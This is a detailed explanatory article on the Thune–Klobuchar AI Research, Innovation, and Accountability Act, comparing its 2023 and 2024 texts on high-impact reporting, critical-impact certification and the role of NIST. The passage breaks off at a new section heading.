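# The Thune–Klobuchar Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act

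## Where the bill came from and what it proposed

The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (AIRIA) was a United States Senate bill that would have put federal rules on certain uses of artificial intelligence. John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced it on 15 November 2023 as S. 3312 of the 118th Congress. Organizations would have had to send the Department of Commerce reports on "high-impact" systems, which are used to decide people's access to things such as jobs, credit and housing. Organizations with "critical-impact" systems, which are used in biometric identification, critical infrastructure and criminal justice, would have had to certify that they met federal testing standards. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the bill and approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it,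 and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Thune, now Senate majority leader, still sees a role for Congress on AI, as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (2026).

### Licensing and self-certification

Axios first reported on the bill in *Thune readies AI certification bill* (18 July 2023). Thune, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, was showing a draft under which companies would test their own AI systems and certify them to the government. ChatGPT had been public for less than eight months. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had announced a "SAFE Innovation Framework" in June and was planning a series of forums on what Congress should do.

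Other senators wanted a new regulator. On 27 July, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed a federal commission to oversee digital platforms. *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (Lenhart, 2023) treated the plan as reaching AI too. On 8 September, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley announced an outline for legislation specifically on AI (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). Under the outline, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk work, such as facial recognition (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). To hold a license, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks, control the quality of its data and report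 harmful incidents, and the body could audit applicants.

Under licensing, a company must apply to the government and wait for approval before it can go ahead. New medicines reach the American market in roughly this way. Under self-certification, the company formally states that its own product meets the official standard, and the government may or may not check later. American carmakers have long certified their own vehicles against federal safety standards, while regulators test some of the cars afterwards and can order recalls. In practice, when the government is slow, licensing holds back good products along with bad ones, while self-certification leaves bad products in use.

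Ryan Wrasse, Thune's communications director, told Axios that self-certification would create fewer bottlenecks with the federal government and allow more innovation. That is a reasonable point about speed, but it leaves open what happens when a company misjudges or misdescribes its own system. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could bring a civil action if nobody fixed the problem. Self-certification also faces the main practical objection to licensing, that it is hard to define which systems need it. Much of the later work on AIRIA went into that definition.

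The two proposals also differed in whom they regulated. Blumenthal and Hawley would have licensed companies that build powerful general models, whatever their customers later did with them. AIRIA put most of its duties on the "deployer", the organization that uses or operates a system, and only for particular uses. The maker of a general chatbot, which would have needed a license under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, would have had nothing to certify under AIRIA unless somebody used the model in one of the listed fields.

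Before Thune introduced the bill, its requirements for high-impact systems became lighter. Axios reported that the July draft would also have required these systems to be self-certified, under a separate impact assessment. By November, their deployers only had to file reports. FedScoop's *Top Republican working on 'light touch' AI bill* (2023) described an autumn draft with new emphasis on the authenticity of online content, the detection of AI-generated media, the government's own use of AI, and fines and outright bans for violators. A Senate source told FedScoop that Thune wanted "a substantive result, not a messaging bill". Unlike the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, the finished bill had statutory language. Fechner (2023), a lawyer at Covington, thought it was one of the first bills with actual text for regulating AI testing and use across industries.

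### Thune's reasons and the other sponsors

Thune made his case in a Senate floor speech on 28 November 2023 (Office of Senator John Thune, 2023). He criticized President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the month before, and the European Union's "heavy-handed regulatory regime", but did not mention licensing. He recommended treating AI as the United States had treated the internet, which he thought grew so fast largely because the government had not weighed it down. He also argued that if regulation slowed American companies, China could pull ahead in a technology with military uses.

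He had two complaints about President Biden's executive order. He said it was too broad because it let agencies regulate all AI systems, down to the algorithms that recommend films. This was an overstatement, since the order consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, and its main direct demand on companies was for reports from developers of the most powerful models. He also argued that companies cannot plan around an executive order because the next president can revoke it. This second complaint proved stronger, as President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

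Thune drew the two halves of his bill from this. The first would let consumers know when a large internet platform shows them AI-generated content. The second would match oversight to the stakes, with self-certification for critical-impact systems and only reporting for high-impact ones. He also said that the bill would not "rush us into regulations" before anyone knew which parts of the technology needed them. He told the Senate that the oversight provisions responded "directly and narrowly" to the recent leap in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The definitions fit that description poorly because they depend on a system's purpose, so a hiring program built on much older techniques could fall under them as easily as one built on ChatGPT.

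Six senators sponsored the bill when it was introduced, all members of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which would have to consider it. Thune and Klobuchar were joined by Republicans Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Democrats John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, signed on later, which kept the parties even at four each.

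The bill's sponsors had different reasons for wanting it. In the press release from Thune's office, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), Thune spoke of rules that would "limit government intervention", and Wicker of protecting AI from "an overly burdensome and reactive approach". Klobuchar said that "our laws need to keep up" and called the bill one step of many. Luján praised its "corporate accountability". Thune held up hands-off internet policy as a model, but Klobuchar was unlikely to admire that policy, since she chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee and had sponsored legislation to restrain the largest online platforms. Self-certification gave her side a federal standard backed by penalties, while letting Thune's side avoid a requirement for advance government approval.

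### NIST, its framework and TEVV

Much of the bill depends on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST's scientists develop measurement methods and publish them along with guidance, which industry and other agencies can adopt or ignore, and the agency does not police companies.

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four activities: govern, map, measure and manage. Take an electricity company that wants software to reroute power during faults. The company governs the risk by deciding who answers for the software and how much failure it will tolerate. It maps the risk by writing down where the software will run, what it is supposed to do and whom a mistake could hurt. It measures the risk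 by testing how often the software fails and in what conditions. It manages the risk by acting on the results, which may mean repairing the software, restricting it, leaving the final decision to reroute power to an engineer or dropping the project.

AIRIA would have kept NIST's risk management framework voluntary but based legal duties on parts of it. The bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023), refers to "the voluntary risk management framework" but provides that deployers of high-impact systems "shall consider" its best practices. The compulsory risk assessment for critical-impact systems also follows the framework's pattern of mapping, measuring and managing risks. A company already using the framework would have had much of the paperwork done.

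The bill's other technical term is TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it does the job its users need in the conditions where they use it. A program that forecasts electricity demand might pass verification because its errors on the test data stay within the agreed limit, but fail validation because the test data contained no heat waves.

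AIRIA defines TEVV broadly to include specifications of realistic performance, methods for testing robustness, quality standards for training and test data, and requirements for fitting a system into the setting where it will operate. The definition also covers monitoring a system's behavior after release, tracking incidents and errors, detecting "emergent properties" (behavior that nobody designed in), and procedures for redress. It does not set the scores a system must reach. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to write those standards for critical-impact systems, and companies would then have certified that their systems met them.

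### The two titles, and Title I in detail

The bill has two parts. Title I, on research and innovation, assigns work to government bodies and places no duties on private companies. Title II, on accountability, requires online platforms to notify users when showing them AI-generated content. It also requires reports on high-impact systems, and risk assessment and self-certification for critical-impact ones. The Secretary enforces these requirements. Title II also directs NIST to advise other federal agencies on overseeing high-impact systems and creates a working group on consumer education.

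The longest section of Title I concerns content provenance, meaning a record of where a picture, recording or text came from and how it has changed since. Within 180 days of enactment, NIST would have begun research on ways to attach and check such records, including watermarks (signals inside the content) and metadata (information that travels with the file). The research would also have covered classifiers, which are models trained to tell AI-generated media from other media. Thune's office compared the project to the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group with its own technical standard for such records.

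The first item on the research list is a way for human authors to sign their work. Signatures have an advantage over labels on AI output because they rely on honest photographers and news agencies, who have a reason to add them, rather than on forgers, who have good reason to leave labels off. However, genuine material that is unsigned may start to look suspect. The bill calls for methods that are "minimally burdensome" for content producers, and it would not have required anyone to use them. Where a method was ready to become a standard, NIST would have given technical help to other agencies and to private standards organizations.

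The bill would have had NIST run a pilot program at no more than two federal agencies to test ways of authenticating the origin of their digital content and any changes to it. NIST would have selected the agencies and released material with the provenance data embedded. The pilot could have run for ten years, with annual briefings to Congress. Within the first year, NIST would also have had to report to Congress with recommendations on whether to "encourage or require" wider use of these methods, so any mandate would have needed a further decision.

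Title I then adds two subjects to the AI research list in NIST's governing statute. The first is best practices for detecting AI-generated text, audio, images and video. The second is anomalous behavior, where an AI system acts in ways its makers did not expect, and safeguards against it. This second subject takes up a few lines and is the closest the title comes to addressing the worry that advanced systems may behave unpredictably. The 2023 heading refers to standards for "emergent and anomalous behavior", but the operative text mentions only anomalous behavior. The later version drops "emergent" from the heading and changes the task from "detect and understand" to "detect and mitigate".

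The last piece is a study by the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office would have had one year to review the laws and policies that keep federal agencies from using AI, and two years to report. The study would have covered how to speed up adoption in areas such as data analysis, paperwork and procurement. It would also have covered whether a system is proportionate to the need, who may have access to it given its capabilities and risks, and how to isolate it from data and other government assets that it does not require. A shorter section would have extended the definitions in federal open-data law to cover "data models" as well as data. Neither version of Title I authorizes any money for the work.

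### One bill number, two texts

A Senate committee can amend a bill line by line, or it can adopt an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces everything after the opening words, "Be it enacted", with a complete new text. The bill keeps its number, sponsors and date of introduction, even if little of the original text remains.

The Commerce Committee proposed replacing the entire text of AIRIA, so the official print, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), contains two whole bills. The original fills the first 58 pages, marked as deleted, and the replacement starts on page 59 with its own short title, which ends in "2024". Below, "the 2023 text" means the bill as Thune and Klobuchar introduced it, and "the 2024 text" means the committee's replacement. Commentary from the winter of 2023 describes definitions that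 the committee later dropped. The committee made small edits to Title I and much larger changes to Title II, including to the tests that decide which systems the bill covers. Formally, the 2024 text remained a proposal, since the full Senate would have had to adopt it before it replaced the original.

Thune introduced the bill on 15 November 2023, and the Senate referred it to the committee the same day. On 31 July 2024 the committee approved the substitute and ordered the bill reported, or sent back to the full Senate. Thune's statement that day, in Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), repeated his sentence about "basic rules of the road" from the original announcement. Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, reported the bill on 18 December 2024, and it went onto the Senate's list of bills awaiting floor action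 as Calendar No. 723. According to the list of actions in Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023*, Cantwell did not file a written report, which committees normally use to explain what they changed and why.

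## High-impact systems: which ones count and what must be disclosed

There is no committee report, so identifying what changed in Title II requires comparing the 2023 text in the Congressional Record with the 2024 text in the U.S. Senate print. The differences begin in section 201, whose definitions determine who must report and on which systems.

### Deployers and developers

The 2023 text defined a deployer as an organization that uses or operates an AI system, for itself or for third parties, unless it is "solely an end user". The bill did not define "end user", which left a common case unclear. If a supermarket chain chooses its staff with a hiring program that a software company runs for it, the chain looks like a deployer, but it could argue that it is only an end user of the software company's product.

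The 2024 text settles most such cases. A customer counts as an end user if the deployer that supplied its system files the required paperwork and the customer does not substantially modify the system. The supermarket chain therefore does not have to report if the software company files, but if the company does not, the chain is not an end user and has to report for itself. An organization also becomes a deployer by substantially modifying a system or training it on new data, so a chain that retrained the program on its own past hires would have to report too.

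A developer designs, codes, produces or owns the underlying system and does not deploy it, so no organization can be both developer and deployer of the same system. Yet the committee added section 209, which requires an entity that is both to meet both sets of requirements. Read literally, the section could apply only to a company that develops one system and deploys another, and that company would have had both sets of duties anyway. The committee presumably had in mind something like a bank that builds its own loan model and then uses it, but it left in place a definition under which that bank is not a developer.

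### Significant risk

Both categories of regulated system depend on "significant risk". The 2023 version of the bill defined this as a risk of harm to people marked by a "combination" of severity, high intensity, high probability and long duration. The 2024 version defined it as either a risk of harm that is high-impact, severe, high-intensity or long-lasting, or a high probability of "substantial" harm.

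The difference matters most for failures that are rare but disastrous. For example, a hospital group might use software to decide which emergency patients see a doctor at once. One time in 100,000, the software sends home somebody who is having a heart attack, and the patient dies. The harm is severe and permanent, but very unlikely for any one patient. If the 2023 definition required all four features together, as its "and" suggests, the software would have fallen outside it. That conclusion might change if the group treated two million patients a year, because it should then expect about 20 such deaths, and at least one would be nearly certain. The 2023 text did not specify whether to measure probability for one person or for everybody, so a company could have chosen the reading that spared it from reporting.

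Under the 2024 text, the software qualifies because death is a severe harm, however unlikely it is. The second branch covers frequent but less severe harms, such as those from a tenant-screening program that wrongly rejects one applicant in five, when most of those rejected find another apartment within weeks. The 2023 test would probably not have covered this program either, because the harm is neither extreme nor lasting.

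The new definition also has a weakness, because its first branch sets no minimum probability. Nearly any medical software could conceivably contribute to somebody's death, so the test, taken literally, would exclude very little in health care. The Commerce Department would have had to set a sensible threshold itself.

### The high-impact test

The 2023 text defines a high-impact system as one "specifically developed with the intended purpose" of making decisions with legal or comparably serious consequences for people's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. The system must also make those decisions in a way that poses a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. Both texts exclude systems solely for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

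The committee changed each part of this definition. Under the 2024 text, whether a system counts depends on what an organization has "specifically deployed" it to do, whatever its makers intended. The text adds government services to the list of fields, which would cover a program that decides who gets unemployment benefits. It includes systems that "substantially replace" human discretion as well as those that make the decision outright. It keeps the significant risk to safety but replaces the risk to rights with a requirement that the system's use "violates rights" under the Constitution or federal law.

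DLA Piper's *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework* (2023), a law firm's analysis from the day after the bill appeared, called the high-impact definition broad. It suggested that the reporting duty might have the largest effect of anything in the bill, because high-impact systems far outnumber critical-impact ones. The list of fields is indeed broad and covers much of ordinary life, but the risk test narrows the definition a great deal. The rights half of the 2023 test covered only constitutional rights, and because the Constitution mainly restrains governments, it applied to little of what private companies do. A private employer that turns away Black applicants, for example, violates a statute, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, rather than the Constitution. Adding "or Federal law" in 2024 extended the test to the statutes against discrimination in hiring, housing and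 lending.

The switch to "violates" undid much of the repair, because a deployer must file its report before launch, when it usually cannot know whether its system violates anyone's rights. For example, a hiring program might pass 50% of the men in a trial run but only 30% of the women. Under federal employment law, that gap may be legal if the employer can show that the program measures something the job requires, though a court would also consider whether a less discriminatory method was available. Those disputes take years and rely on evidence from actual use.

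This wording of the rights test would also have produced few reports before launch. A company that believed its system was lawful would conclude that it had nothing to report under the test, while one that knew its system was unlawful ought not to launch it, and would come close to confessing if it filed. The test would mainly have added a charge of failing to report after a court had found discrimination. The earlier wording, a risk to rights, suited a report due before launch much better.

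### Three systems put to the test

Suppose the supermarket chain's hiring program rejects the weakest half of résumés before any person sees them. It meets the 2023 purpose test because its makers designed it for hiring decisions. It probably fails the risk test, because the chain is a private employer and losing a job application rarely endangers anybody's safety. The program also meets the purpose test in the 2024 text, but under that text it is high-impact only if it discriminates illegally. A report would therefore be required only if the program were biased, and the chain may be unable to tell whether it is.

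A model that scores loan applications but leaves the decision to a loan officer is harder to classify. The 2023 phrase "making decisions" could cover the model or only the officer. The 2024 text covers a system that makes the decision or substantially replaces human discretion, which on its face excludes a model that only advises. The committee's definition of critical-impact systems also covers those that "facilitate" a human decision. The high-impact definition lacks that word, so the committee probably meant to leave advisory models out. But an officer who spends a minute on each file and follows the score 99 times in 100 has arguably handed the discretion to the model. A regulator would have to know how officers use the scores to tell whether the model is covered, and the rule gives a bank a reason to keep an employee in the process who seldom disagrees with the model.

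The 2023 definition excludes a general-purpose chatbot, even if a landlord uses it to decide who gets an apartment, because nobody developed it specifically for that purpose. Under the 2024 text, a landlord who set the chatbot to choose among applicants would be deploying it for a listed purpose. The landlord would count as the deployer because the chatbot's maker files no report that could make the landlord an end user. The risk test would still apply. Asking the chatbot how to write a rental application would create no duties for anyone.

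### The transparency report

The deployer must send its report to the Secretary of Commerce before putting a high-impact system into use, and every year after that. It must also send an update after a material change to the system's purpose or to the type of data the system processes or trains on. Section 203 has no size threshold, so a landlord with ten apartments could have to file the same report as a national property company. The section also does not provide for publishing the reports, so a rejected tenant would not necessarily see them.

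Under the 2023 text, the supermarket chain's report would have had to describe the hiring program's purpose, uses, setting and benefits, the data it takes in, the testing before launch, any outside systems or datasets it relies on, and the monitoring after launch. The chain would have had to include performance measures and known limitations only "if available", which is a generous exception because a regulator would want that information most.

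The 2024 report is mostly about the company. Its contents closely follow the bill's risk assessment for critical-impact systems, which follows NIST's Risk Management Framework. The chain would explain its policies for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, how it matches that effort to its own risk tolerance, how it tracks risks over time and how it would respond to a failure. It would still describe the program's capabilities, goals and expected costs and benefits, but it would no longer have to list the data the program takes in or the tests it passed before launch. A company with a well-run compliance department could therefore write a good report even if its hiring program was bad.

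The committee also removed fairness from the traits of trustworthy AI, though it was the most relevant trait for systems that screen job applicants and tenants. The 2023 text listed these traits only in the assessment for critical-impact systems, ending with "fair with harmful bias managed", a phrase from NIST's framework. The 2024 text extends the list to high-impact reports but replaces that phrase with protecting constitutional rights and complying with federal law. The new wording still covers illegal discrimination but not harmful bias that is legal, such as an interview program marking down Americans with a rural accent.

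Developers report to their customers instead of the government. A developer that agrees to supply a high-impact system must give the deployer the information it reasonably needs for its report. This includes the size and sources of the training data, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, the model's size and architecture, its known risks, and a list of permitted, restricted and prohibited uses. The 2024 text adds "reasonably foreseeable" risks and recommended safeguards. AI companies guard some of this information closely. OpenAI, for example, had declined to publish the size or architecture of GPT-4.

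Neither version of the bill requires deployers to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, even to the Secretary. The 2023 version was broader, since it also protected legally privileged material and anything "relating to" a trade secret. Even under the narrower version, a deployer could plausibly withhold an internal test showing that its program does badly with older applicants by treating it as confidential business information. Section 203 gives developers no such exception, but section 208, which covers enforcement, sets no fine for refusing to cooperate if the developer's system is high-impact. A deployer would therefore risk a penalty while depending on information that the bill gave it no way to make the developer provide.

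When the Secretary learns that a deployer has not complied, the Secretary must immediately notify it and order it to submit the report. If the deployer does not submit the report within 15 days, the Secretary may use the fines in section 208. DLA Piper wrote that this deadline applies to developers, but both texts apply it to deployers. A deployer that files only after the government catches it can still avoid a penalty, so it risks little by waiting. The procedure is also poorly suited to reports that are on time but inadequate, because the only order it provides for is an order to submit a report.

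Another change in 2024 could have excused many companies from filing any reports. The 2023 text required the Secretary to work with other agencies to remove duplicate requirements within 90 days, and every year after that. Under the 2024 text, if a company manages risk in line with another federal agency's applicable rules or supervisory guidance, the Secretary instead "shall deem" it to be in compliance with all of section 203. The other agency's rules need not mention AI or require a report. Banks are the clearest example, since the Federal Reserve had issued guidance on managing the risks of models as early as 2011. A bank that followed it could have argued that its loan model needed no transparency report, even if the model met the definition of a high-impact system. Insurers would have had fewer federal rules or guidance documents to rely on, because the states do most insurance regulation.

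Estimates of the burden differed. DLA Piper expected the reports in the 2023 text to require new testing and monitoring, with significant effects. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), classed the reporting and notice duties in the 2024 text as mandates on private companies but expected the marginal cost to be small, without giving a figure. The lower estimate is believable for companies that already have risk policies to describe, and the exemption for companies under other agencies' rules would have reduced the cost further.

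### The notice for generative AI

If a platform uses generative AI to produce content its users see, Section 202 requires it to tell them so clearly before they interact with that content. This requirement is separate from the high-impact rules and applies regardless of risk. The platform may let users choose to see the notice only the first time. The duty would have begun 180 days after enactment.

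Users learn from this notice that the platform uses generative AI, but not which pictures or paragraphs are AI-generated, because the notice does not label individual items. It also does not cover fakes that users make elsewhere and upload, because it concerns content that the platform itself generates.

The 2023 text covered any public-facing website or consumer app available in the United States, including search engines. It exempted noncommercial research sites and small operators that had no more than 500 employees, averaged under $50 million in annual receipts, and handled personal data on fewer than a million people a year. Small operators had to meet all three conditions, so a weather app with twelve employees, little revenue and two million registered users would have had to post the notice.

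The committee narrowed the duty to platforms that "predominantly" provide a community forum for user-generated content, such as social networks and video-sharing sites. This excluded search engines, online shops, news sites and, most likely, ChatGPT's own website, which is mainly for talking to a chatbot. The committee also dropped the size tests, so even a small hobbyists' forum with an AI feature would have needed a notice. On the day of the committee's vote, Senator John Thune's office still described the duty as applying to "large internet platforms".

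Thune's summary added that the Commerce Department could enforce the notice, which is only partly true. The Secretary could order a platform to fix a violation and, after 15 days, "take enforcement action under section 208". But in either text, section 208 sets penalties only for deployers of high-impact systems and organizations that deploy critical-impact ones, not for platform operators as such. The Attorney General could sue to collect a civil penalty for noncompliance with the Act, but that power is of little use where the Act sets no penalty. An ordinary social network could therefore probably have ignored the order without being fined. One that also deployed a high-impact hiring system might have been liable, by an accident of drafting, because the Secretary could fine such a deployer for "each violation" of the Act.

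### NIST and the other agencies

The bill also tried to get existing regulators to oversee high-impact systems in their own fields. Under the 2023 text, NIST would have had a year to write sector-specific recommendations for individual agencies, and would have updated them at least every two years. It might have advised the housing department, for instance, to set standards for tenant-screening software. The head of the agency would have had 90 days to say in writing whether the agency would adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for any adoption and reasons for any refusal. The public could have obtained both the recommendation and the response.

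The drafters evidently took this from transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate airlines or railroads. Section 1135 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of the Board's recommendations within 90 days, and it gives the same three choices in nearly the same wording. An older version, reprinted in FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* (2024), also had the Board comment to Congress on the Secretary's progress reports. AIRIA gave the equivalent job to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' spending and rules.

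An agency can refuse under this arrangement, but it must explain why in public, which is awkward if an accident follows. The method has lasted in transport, where the Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) still requires a written answer within 90 days, or 30 for urgent recommendations. It might have worked less well for AI. The Board is independent of the department it advises and writes its recommendations after investigating particular crashes. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and would have given general advice about software, without a specific accident as evidence.

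The committee dropped the requirement for written answers. Under the 2024 text, NIST writes guidelines for agencies within a year, and each agency has two years from enactment to draw up its own oversight plan. Agencies "shall follow" the guidelines, so they can no longer refuse outright, but they decide what following them means in their own field. The public also loses its right to see the agencies' reasons. The committee kept annual status reports to the Office of Management and Budget. In May 2024, two months before the committee's vote, Congress made nearly the opposite choice for transport when it kept the written answers and repealed the annual reports on the status of recommendations.

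Section 205 of the new text has a drafting error. It defines an "agency oversight plan" as the guideline that NIST writes, so, read literally, agencies would have reported each year on NIST's document instead of their own plans. The list of agencies is also strange because it includes all fourteen cabinet departments other than Defense but omits the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforce much of the federal law on hiring and lending. The Secretary could have added them.

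Neither text gave these agencies new powers over companies. But under the 2024 text, any guidance they issued could have exempted companies from reporting to Commerce. For example, a landlord who followed housing department guidance on managing the risks of tenant-screening software would no longer have had to report to the Secretary.

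## Critical-impact systems: risk assessment, self-certification and penalties

The bill would have required deployers of high-impact systems only to file reports. Companies with critical-impact systems would also have had to meet federal testing standards, once the Secretary had written them, and certify that they did.

### What makes a system critical-impact

The 2023 text, as printed in the Congressional Record, covers systems whose decisions have "a legal or similarly significant effect" in one of three fields: the collection of biometric data, such as images of faces, by identification systems without consent; the direct management and operation of critical infrastructure, including infrastructure in space; and criminal justice. The system must also pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. Both texts exclude systems solely for the Defense Department or an intelligence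 agency.

The committee extended this definition to systems that "facilitate" a human decision, so a company could not avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. It also extended the definition to cover analyzing biometric data as well as collecting it, which matters because identification mostly means comparing a new image with stored ones.

The committee narrowed the infrastructure part of the definition. The 2023 text used the general definition in the USA PATRIOT Act, which covers systems so vital that losing them would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health. Companies would have had to judge for themselves whether they qualified. Under the 2024 text in the U.S. Senate print, the Secretary of Homeland Security must have determined that the infrastructure is critical, and it must belong to one of six kinds: transportation, energy, electrical, communications,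 manufacturing, or water and hazardous materials. This leaves out space, banks, hospitals and the food supply. Only an "operational component" involved in direct management counts, so an electricity company's billing software would be exempt.

In both texts, the duties fall on a "critical-impact AI organization", which the bill defines as a nongovernmental deployer. The duties therefore don't apply to governments, which run most of the criminal justice system and much of the country's infrastructure.

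### Police, power companies and frontier models

Suppose a detective runs an image from a shop's camera through a face-recognition program. The program returns the five closest matches from a database of mug shots, and the detective picks a suspect. The program's maker could argue under the 2023 text that the program had decided nothing, but the 2024 text covers programs that facilitate a decision, which this one plainly does. A false match could put an innocent person in jail, a severe harm that arguably meets the 2024 risk test.

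Even so, the police department would have no duties, because it is part of the government. The vendor would have duties only if it was a deployer. If it ran the searches on its own servers, it would be operating the system for a third party and would have to assess and certify it. If it sold the program for the police to install on their own computers, it would normally be only a developer, and nobody would have to assess or certify the system. The vendor could therefore avoid certification by changing how it delivered the product, although under the 2024 text it might become a deployer if it retrained the program on new photographs.

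If a supermarket chain scans faces at the door for known shoplifters, its system would qualify as critical-impact only if it endangered somebody's safety, because the Constitution does not generally restrain private companies. The constitutional rights test therefore mostly covers government uses, even though the duties apply only to private organizations. The two overlap mainly where a private contractor runs a system for the government.

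Software that reroutes electricity during faults clearly manages infrastructure directly. A regional blackout could kill people but is unlikely in any one year, so the software might not have counted as critical-impact under the 2023 test, which seemed to require high probability as well as severity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made this point with the example of an infrastructure software failure in its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024). It proposed that any one of the listed features should be enough, and the committee's new definition comes close to that. Ownership would still have mattered, because the city department that supplies Los Angeles with electricity could have used the same software as a private utility without assessing or certifying it.

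Neither text would have based a company's duties on how capable its model was, even for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). If an electricity company had built such a model into its control room, the resulting system would have been critical-impact and the electricity company would have been its deployer.

The model's maker might also be a deployer if it ran the model on its own servers for the electricity company. The high-impact definition in the 2024 text covers only systems "specifically deployed" for a listed purpose, but the critical-impact definition covers any system "used or intended to be used" for one. Read literally, the critical-impact definition could make the maker responsible for a use it did not know about. The Secretary would probably have had to settle this early.

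The Future of Life Institute wanted the definition to include every general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4, because such systems can have abilities that nobody trained them to have. Many models have since surpassed GPT-4. The 2023 text's list of assessment topics mentions a "critical-impact foundation model", which may be a remnant of a similar idea. The text does not define the term or use it again, and the committee deleted it.

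### The risk assessment

A company would have had to finish a risk assessment of a critical-impact system at least 30 days before releasing it. In the 2023 text, the deadline depended on when the company made the system "publicly available", so it didn't cover software used inside a control room, which is never released to the public. The 2024 text added "deployed", which extended the deadline to that software.

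The assessment has four subject areas, which follow NIST's framework. The electricity company would describe:

- its policies on AI risk, including how it meets legal requirements and how much risk it will tolerate
- the software's setting, abilities, uses, expected costs and benefits, and the risks of each component
- the methods and metrics it uses to test the software and track risks over time
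- how it ranks risks and responds to them, including its plans for recovery after a failure

It would have had to show that it addressed all four "through a documented TEVV process". However, the company would have set its own risk tolerance, even though its customers would suffer much of the harm from a blackout. The bill does not define any level of risk as too high.

The company would have had to update the assessment at least every two years. It could conclude that nothing significant had changed, but it would still have had to summarize, where practicable, any significant departures from the expected performance. The assessment rules would not have required an earlier update if the company rebuilt the system between updates. The deployer of a high-impact system, by contrast, would have had to report a material change in the system's purpose or type of data.

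The reporting deadlines are also looser than those for high-impact systems. A company has 90 days after completing an assessment to send the Secretary a report outlining it. If the electricity company finished its assessment on 1 June and switched the software on 30 days later, on 1 July, its report would not be due until 30 August, when the software would have been running for 60 days. A landlord would have to report on a high-impact tenant-screening program before using it.

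The Secretary could ask for more information but could not stop a company from releasing a system to the public because of what the report or the answers showed. The Future of Life Institute objected that this kept the government from acting on the most thorough evaluation it would have. The sponsors had a reason for the rule, since a power to block releases based on a report could easily become the licensing that Thune wanted to avoid. But the rule had no exception for a report that described a serious and imminent danger.

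### From advisory committee to certificate

The Secretary would first have had 180 days to set up an advisory committee of up to 15 members from companies, universities, consumer groups and other organizations. The 2024 text adds unions representing technology workers to that list. The committee would have advised on the standards and tried to reach consensus recommendations, but could not have vetoed a standard.

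The bill would have required the Secretary to produce a three-year certification plan within a year of enactment. The plan would list the proposed standards, estimate when each would appear and set out a process for deciding whether a standard was necessary or duplicated an international one. The committee added a requirement that the plan include "a mechanism for determining compliance". No standard could be issued until the plan had gone to the advisory committee and Congress.

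The Secretary would then have issued the TEVV standards. Each draft would have gone to the advisory committee and been open to public comment. The 2023 text required the standards to align with any relevant ones from private standards organizations. The 2024 text required that they "not unintentionally contradict" those standards, which presumably would have let the Secretary depart from an industry standard deliberately.

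A standard would normally take effect between 180 days and one year after the Secretary issued it. If the plan took its full year, the first standard could bind companies about 18 months after enactment at the earliest, and only if the Secretary finished the drafting, committee review and public comment while still preparing the plan. The bill sets no deadline for any particular standard, and one issued at the end of the three-year plan could take effect five years after enactment.

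A company would then certify to the Secretary that its system met the applicable standards, and would not need to wait for an answer. It could not issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it had constructive knowledge that the certificate was materially false or misleading. Constructive knowledge means what a careful company would have known, so a company that skipped an obvious test could not plead ignorance. The committee changed the heading from "Self-certification of compliance" to "Certification of compliance" but did not change the procedure.

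The bill does not set a date for the certificate or require a new one after an update, which is a serious omission for software. A company that found its system no longer met a standard would have had to tell the Secretary without undue delay and fix the problem. Within ten days of giving notice, it would also have had to report what had gone wrong and what it had done for the people affected.

Each new standard would also have reduced disclosure, because once a standard covered one of the assessment's four subject areas, the company no longer had to answer the Secretary's questions on that area. A standard from another agency or a private organization could have the same effect if the Secretary considered it appropriate. This was evidently meant to spare companies from having to explain their methods as well as meet a standard. But the duty to answer would have ended when the standard was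 issued, and the standard would normally not have bound anyone for at least another 180 days. During that time, the Secretary would have had neither the answers nor a certificate. Even after companies certified compliance, the Secretary would have had less of the information needed to check their certificates.

### The model in vehicle-safety law

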